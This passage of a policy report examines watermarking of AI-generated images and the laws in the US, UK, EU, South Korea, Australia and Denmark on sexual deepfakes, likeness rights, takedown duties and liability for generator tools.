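China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generation services to the public must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible one on content that could mislead people, including generated and swapped faces. Social networks must look for the metadata and show users a notice. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools for doing so. They mainly address services, so they apply much more clearly to Alibaba when it runs Wan for Chinese customers than to a hobbyist abroad who has downloaded the model.

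California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to add a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026. The law deals with modified models through licences. A provider must require its licensees to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Revocation could stop a company from selling an app, but it does not remove copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

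The amendment also applies to hosts, which makes California's approach the most relevant to open weights. From January 2027, sites that offer generators for download may not knowingly provide ones that lack the required disclosures, and large social networks must show users the provenance data they find. Hugging Face and Civitai could check for a working watermark when someone uploads a base model, before it spreads widely. The word "knowingly" may limit the effect, because a site that doesn't test its models may not know which ones lack a watermark.

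### What rates would make marking worthwhile

A mark helps only if several things go right in turn:

share of fakes flagged = share made with marking tools × share whose makers leave the mark in place × share detected after editing and sharing

If the 50 systems in the survey each produced the same number of fakes, nobody removed a mark, and every mark was as durable as Stable Signature's, a platform would flag about 25% of heavily edited fakes (0.38 × 0.65). With the Hugging Face rate of 20% in place of 38%, it would flag 13%. Both estimates are too high, because most of the marks in the survey were metadata, which is less durable than Stable Signature's mark.

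Flagging 13% of fakes could still justify a minute of fine-tuning, as long as nobody treats an unmarked picture as real. If 10 of every 100 advertisements showing a politician are fake and a platform flags a quarter of the fakes, 7.5 of the 97.5 unflagged advertisements are fake, so the absence of a flag lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.7%. If the platform flagged 90% of the fakes, the risk would fall to about 1%, and a missing flag would be useful evidence that an advertisement is real. To reach 90%, all three shares in the formula would have to average about 97%, which is hard to imagine while unmarked open models are in wide use.

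A label on the fake Carney advertisement might have stopped Judy Skene from making her first payment to the fraudsters, but only if Facebook had checked the file before showing it to her. Professional fraudsters also have the strongest reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark. Signing genuine videos may therefore protect people better than marking fake ones. If a prime minister's office signed its recordings, a platform could refuse any advertisement that used his face without a valid signature, whichever generator had made it. A live call has no file for a platform to inspect, so the victim's video program would have to do the checking.

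With political fakes, more depends on what platforms show their users. Most of the fake videos of Canadian influencers carried no AI label on TikTok, and a hidden watermark cannot inform voters if no platform checks for it. Forged watermarks are also most dangerous in politics, because a politician could cite one to dismiss a genuine recording.

Labels help least against sexual images, which hurt the person depicted even when everyone knows they are fake. The European Parliament and Council describe such material as sexual violence and abuse, and they respond to it with a ban. The European Commission adds that marking an image does not make it lawful.

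A hidden mark could still help the person depicted prove to an employer that the picture is false, and a platform could use the mark to block synthetic nudity at upload. If developers gave extractors to helplines and removal services, marks could also help show how much of this imagery comes from open models. Suppose a helpline checked a random sample of 10,000 images and found one model's mark in 650. If tests showed that the mark survives 65% of the time, about 1,000 of the images would have come from marked copies of that model. The true number would be higher if some users had removed the mark, but investigators currently lack even a minimum estimate.

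## Can the law reach image makers, hosts and developers?

Even when everyone accepts that a picture is fake, the person in it may want it taken down and someone held responsible. Lawmakers first targeted people who publish sexual fakes and have only recently turned to the suppliers of the tools. Hardly any of the resulting laws mention model weights, so their effect on an open generator or a LoRA often depends on definitions written for pictures and websites.

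### People who make or share sexual fakes

The main American federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025. It prohibits knowingly publishing a "digital forgery" online without the consent of the person shown, and threatening to do so. The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one, so it does not cover obvious cartoons.

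If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the picture does not show a matter of public concern, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The last condition could make it harder to prosecute forgeries of pornography performers, who are among the people most often copied, although a forged scene shows something they never did.

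The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish", so it is uncertain whether sending a fake to one friend counts as publishing it. Making a fake of an adult and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes the person consents. Creating the image is a crime in itself, whatever the maker's motive, though a "reasonable excuse" is a defence. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to the online-safety charity SWGfL, which adds that Scotland and Northern Ireland were still considering similar laws.

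Asking for such a picture is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked is in another country. The offence also covers requests addressed to nobody in particular and accepting someone's offer to make a picture. An English user who asks strangers on 4chan for a fake of a real woman without her consent could now be guilty even if nobody answers, which is what usually happens there.

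*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), describes South Korea's law as one of the most comprehensive because it also punishes people who buy, keep or watch sexual deepfakes. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women is narrower. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law, so some people in the EU may not yet have its protection.

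| Place | Making a sexual fake of an adult | Sharing it | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Not covered | Crime | 2 years |
| England and Wales | Crime | Crime | 6 months for making, 2 years for the most serious sharing |
| South Korea | Crime | Crime | 7 years, or 3 for possessing or watching |
| Australia, federal law | Makes the sharing offence more serious | Crime | 6 years, or 7 if the sharer also made it |
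| EU directive | Covered only if the maker then publishes it | Crime if likely to cause serious harm | At least 1 year, set by each country |

The first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came on 8 September 2026, when a federal court in Ohio gave James Strahler 15 years. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that his devices held more than 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. He had sent one woman fakes showing her with male relatives, and had posted fakes of local boys with their mothers and grandmothers. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The Act allows at most two years for a forgery of an adult and three for one of a child, so much of his sentence must reflect the other crimes. Someone who posted a single fake of a colleague could expect a far shorter sentence.

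Australia's first federal sentence was much lighter. William Yeates turned a teenage girl's graduation photo into pornography and shared it. The court sentenced him to two years and three months but released him under an order that spares him immediate prison. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found "no malicious motive". Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that the victim told the court that, although the images were fake, their impact was painfully real. If the law had required proof of intent to harm, Yeates might not have been convicted at all, which is a good argument for basing the offence on consent.

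All these offences concern intimate pictures. Whoever used Mark Carney's face to sell a bogus investment can be prosecuted for fraud, under laws that cover deepfakes as well as forged letters. Most countries have no comparable general offence for political impersonation, and a victim may have to sue for defamation.

### What hosts have to take down

Since 19 May 2026, American platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), the person shown or an authorized representative must make the request, help the platform find the image, state in good faith that the person shown did not consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Another law firm, ZwillGen, says the duty covers a broad range of sites and apps that host user posts.

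The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces the deadline and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The day after the duty began, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints page. Neither step imposed a penalty. That month the FTC also asked for public comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address how platforms target advertisements. Such an update could eventually do more about fake investment advertisements than any rule on face generators.

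The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* imposes a similar 48-hour duty. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the duty extends to search engines, and that defying an order about intimate images from Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a crime. Ministers can also set up a register of known images for platforms to block.

The British duty extends to content that is the same or "substantially the same", as the UK government put it when proposing the text. This matters for generated pictures because someone with a LoRA of an actress can run it again with different random noise and get a nearly identical picture that a search for exact copies would miss. Even the British wording may not cover a new scene with the same face.

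A woman who finds a LoRA of herself on a model-sharing site might want the site to remove the file as well as its example pictures. Neither 48-hour rule was written with model files in mind. The American definition of a visual depiction includes data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and the English creation offence uses similar words. She could argue that a LoRA trained on her face is data of this kind. But a stored photograph converts back into the same photograph, whereas a LoRA needs a base model, a description and some noise to produce anything, and the result is different each time. A reasonable person also could not mistake the file, which is a list of numbers, for an authentic picture. The more natural reading is that the rules cover the example pictures but not the file.

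Courts have disagreed on a related question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, an English judge ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court ruled that a language model able to reproduce song lyrics did contain copies of them. Both were first-instance rulings and neither concerned intimate images, but they suggest that a LoRA that reproduces a particular nude photograph might be treated differently from one that has only learned a face.

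In Britain, a site that stores a tool for making fake intimate images can also be criminally liable. It escapes liability only if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it does know. A site that ignores a clear complaint about a LoRA made for nudes therefore risks liability, even without a fixed deadline for removal. The EU's Digital Services Act works similarly, because it defines illegal content as any "information" that breaks EU or national law, and a model file is information. A complaint under the Act would succeed only if some other law made supplying the file illegal.

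### People who supply the tools

In April 2025, Arkansas passed one of the most direct laws on developers. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (Act 827, 2025) makes it a crime to create or distribute a realistic sexual fake without consent. It also lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of the technology used to make the fake, if a prompt-based generator produced all or most of it and the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards".

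Victims can also sue developers, and the text does not make their claims depend on whether the developer had safeguards. Under a literal reading, a company with excellent safeguards could owe damages because one user got past them. The legislature did not write a fault requirement, but a court might well infer one.

Other gaps matter more for open models. The Act does not define "developer" or "safeguards". If someone combines Stable Diffusion, an identity adapter and a LoRA that a stranger trained, any of three developers might have supplied "the technology". It is also unclear whether a filter that users can delete counts as a safeguard. The Act defines deepfake material as any realistic false depiction of an identifiable person, sexual or not. Read most literally, this would require developers to have safeguards against generating realistic likenesses in general, which is the purpose of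 a tool like InstantID, but the Act's title and the offence it refers to make a narrower reading much more likely.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, came out of the music industry's worry about cloned voices. It allows suits against anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. An unauthorized LoRA of a singer closely fits that description. Wan does not, since people use it for all kinds of video. Identity adapters are harder to classify because their main function is to copy a face, but not necessarily without permission.

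England and Wales went further on 29 June 2026, when it became a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the term clearly covers model weights. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant supplied the thing for that use. Its name, example pictures, the site it appeared on and what its maker wrote about it would all be relevant.

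A defendant can avoid liability by proving that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. This puts the burden on the supplier, as Semenzin wants. Even someone who sells a "nudify" app only to consenting adults would need a way to check their consent. For an open model, the steps would have to work after release, so filtering the training data might count for a good deal more than a licence term, which might count for very little. Developers' own reports could also become evidence. If several companies show that they filter their data and test which capabilities fine-tuning restores, a company that does neither will find it hard to argue that it took all reasonable steps.

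The police have advice on the offence in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October.

Regulators rather than criminal courts enforce the EU's ban, which began on 2 December. Fines for practices the AI Act prohibits can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so whether a man can be punished for making a fake of his neighbour at home depends on national criminal law.

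| Law | General open model | LoRA of one person | Academic face adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 827 | State can sue if safeguards were not reasonable; victims' claims have no such condition | Same, if a LoRA counts as image generation technology | Same; no research exception |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Probably not covered | Probably covered if the person did not authorize it | Unclear |
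| England and Wales, tool offence | Probably not covered unless features or marketing point to nudes | Covered if supplied for nudes; unclear if it looks innocent | Same test; no general research defence |
| EU ban | Covers systems without adequate safeguards; unclear for weights alone | Unclear if someone shares only the file | Exempt if made solely for research; a public demo may end the exemption |

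A university group that publishes a face adapter for portraits faces little risk under the English offence, because nobody would reasonably think the adapter was for making nudes. A group that trains a model to undress people, in order to build a detector for such pictures, is more exposed. It could try the defence for acts done to prevent or detect crime, but relying on that without legal advice would be risky. Parliament was more careful with models that generate child sexual abuse material. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organizations possess such models for testing. Extending that power to models that generate adult material would be a simple improvement.

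Most enforcement so far has targeted apps, not people who publish model weights. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites. Within a year, ten were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. In November 2025, Ofcom fined another operator, Itai Tech, £50,000, but for failing to check visitors' ages. These are small sums, and closing a website does not show that its users stopped making fakes.

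xAI has become the main test of what a large developer owes. People depicted in Grok's pictures have sued it, arguing that it should be liable for them. In July 2026 the company sued one of its own users over sexual images of children, as Masnick reports on the technology blog Techdirt. The two positions are compatible in law, since a user and a supplier can both be responsible, but a suit against one user does nothing for the other people in the pictures.

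### Rights in a likeness

Laws on intimate images do not help Cole Bennett, whose face was used in political videos, or Emily Schuman, whose selfie was used to sell weight-loss drugs. A general right to control the use of one's likeness would help them both. Many American states have such a right, but it varies and usually covers only commercial uses.

The NO FAKES bill, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of one's face and voice. Hosts would have to remove unauthorized replicas once notified. The bill would also make suppliers liable for tools designed mainly to replicate a "specifically identified" person without permission. That wording would cover an unauthorized LoRA of an actress but not WithAnyone, which works on any face. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

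The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but they do not apply to sexually explicit replicas. A comedian could put a senator in an absurd sketch, and a researcher could publish fakes in a paper about detection. Critics reply that a host with thousands of notices will not check which replicas are satire. Another worry is that the right can be licensed, so a young actor desperate for work might sign away control of his face. The bill partly addresses this by limiting such licences to ten years.

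In 2025, Denmark's government proposed putting the right in its copyright law instead. Anyone, famous or not, could object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal exempts satire, parody and criticism of society or of people in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. It has no explicit exception for research. A laboratory that did not publish its fakes would not need one, because the proposal covers only publication, but a team that wanted to share a test set of fakes of real politicians might.

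### One picture of three people

Suppose a man uses a multi-person generator to make a realistic picture of three adult colleagues, Maya, Ruth and Carl, naked together. Carl agreed to it, but Maya and Ruth know nothing about it until the man posts it on a large social network.

| Regime | Who may sue | Who may demand removal | Does Carl's consent cover the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Nobody; it gives victims no right to sue | Maya or Ruth, or a representative | No |
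| England and Wales | Nobody under the creation offence; privacy or data protection law may help | Maya or Ruth under the 48-hour duty; ministers can also authorize "trusted flaggers" | No |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Maya and Ruth, against the man and the generator's developer | No removal procedure, but a court can order it | No |
| Denmark's proposal | Maya and Ruth, against the man | Maya or Ruth, through the EU's notice procedure | No |

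Each regime assesses the picture separately for each person in it, so the picture is lawful with respect to one of the three people and unlawful with respect to the other two. None of the texts deals directly with what happens if Carl wants the picture to stay up. A platform that receives a valid request from Maya would have to stop showing her, which in practice usually means deleting the whole picture. It might be able to blur her instead, though the American Act requires the platform to remove the depiction and does not mention edited versions.

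The man might say that Carl told him the others had agreed. In England and Wales, the court would ask whether it was reasonable for him to believe this, taking into account anything he did to find out. Carl's word alone seems a poor basis for that belief when the man could have messaged each woman to check. Carl's own agreement may also be limited, because under the American Act, consent to the making of an intimate picture does not establish consent to its publication.

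The result is less certain if Carl posts the picture himself. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts people who publish a forgery of themselves naked or engaged in sexual conduct. Before the Act passed, victims' advocates warned that someone could use this exemption to publish a picture of another person just by appearing in it. A court might limit the exemption to the publisher's own part of the picture, but the Act does not say so. The removal duty has no such exemption, so Maya and Ruth could still get the picture taken down.

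English law also has a rule for edits to real photographs. If Maya had posed for a nude photograph and the man only adjusted its colours, he would not have created a fake of her. If he added Ruth, the result would be a fake of Maya too, because it would show someone who was not there, and he would need both women's consent to the new picture.

The women have much less legal protection if the scene changes slightly. If only Carl is naked and the generator shows Maya and Ruth fully clothed beside him, the English and Arkansas offences probably protect neither woman, even though the picture could humiliate both. If all three are clothed and appear to be at a neo-Nazi rally, only the Danish proposal clearly applies. Under the other regimes, the three would have to rely on defamation or another law and show that viewers believed the picture was real or that it caused some other injury the law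 recognizes.

### Free-speech objections

In the United States, the Constitution limits how far such laws can go. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick calls the law "ridiculously overbroad", though he has no sympathy for the company and thinks people should shun anyone who uses such apps. A ban on a technology has to distinguish a tool for making fake nude images of classmates from an image editor that a painter or a swimwear company might use, and banning a more general tool prevents more lawful expression.

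Supporters of tool laws can answer that the better-drafted ones draw this distinction. The English offence depends on what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, and the EU allows general tools with adequate safeguards. This reply works well for "nudify" apps but less well for base models. A small developer who cannot predict what a court will find reasonable may decide not to publish, and nobody would see the lost work.

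Cole notes that advocates of online speech fear the 48-hour deadline could lead to misuse and censorship. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up a fake but normally risks nothing for deleting a lawful picture, and the American Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for contesting the removal. Someone could use false reports against a sex educator or a news site. But a slower process would give fakes more time to spread, and a fake can spread through a school in an afternoon. Platforms could reduce both risks by hiding a reported picture at once and letting the uploader object before they delete it for good.

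Courts have protected political fakes more than sexual ones. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, ruling that one conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and that the other violated the First Amendment. State courts have upheld several laws against sharing real intimate photographs, including Minnesota's in 2020. They relied largely on privacy, a rationale that fits forgeries imperfectly because a fake nude reveals no true fact about anyone. Its harm is closer to that of defamation, except that it hurts the person even when nobody believes it. American courts have not yet settled whether that difference matters.

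Courts have given some weight to whether the victim exists. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse material at home if it shows no real child, according to Cole. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing it. The ruling is less of an obstacle to applying the law to likeness-preserving generators than it may seem, because they are designed to depict real people.

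### Finding the person responsible

An offence is of little use if the police cannot identify the offender, and closed services make identification easier. Masnick writes that X's reports to NCMEC led to some of the arrests of people who used Grok to make abuse material. Someone who runs Wan on a home computer leaves no such record, and investigators can usually connect him to a picture only after he shares it or they seize the computer for some other reason.

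Strahler was easy to find because he kept contacting his victims. One woman and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Harassment by former partners, classmates and colleagues often leaves such evidence, so the new offences may work best for private victims who know, or can guess, who targeted them. The offences will do much less for actresses, because fakes of them often come from anonymous strangers on forums such as 4chan.

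Tool laws are especially weak across borders. The English offence applies to British citizens and companies wherever they act, but it may not cover a foreign team that uploads weights from abroad to a foreign site, even if people in London download them. A victim in Arkansas who wanted to sue a hobbyist in another country would have to learn his name, persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over him, and then collect any damages.

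Hosts are easier to reach, if the country they are in cooperates. Strahler had posted images on Motherless, a pornography site hosted in the Netherlands. Dutch authorities took the site offline in May 2026, after an investigation by CNN. A host can also leave a market, as Civitai did in July 2025 when it blocked visitors from the UK because of the Online Safety Act. The block made its models harder for British users to reach, but anyone with software that hides their location could still get them.
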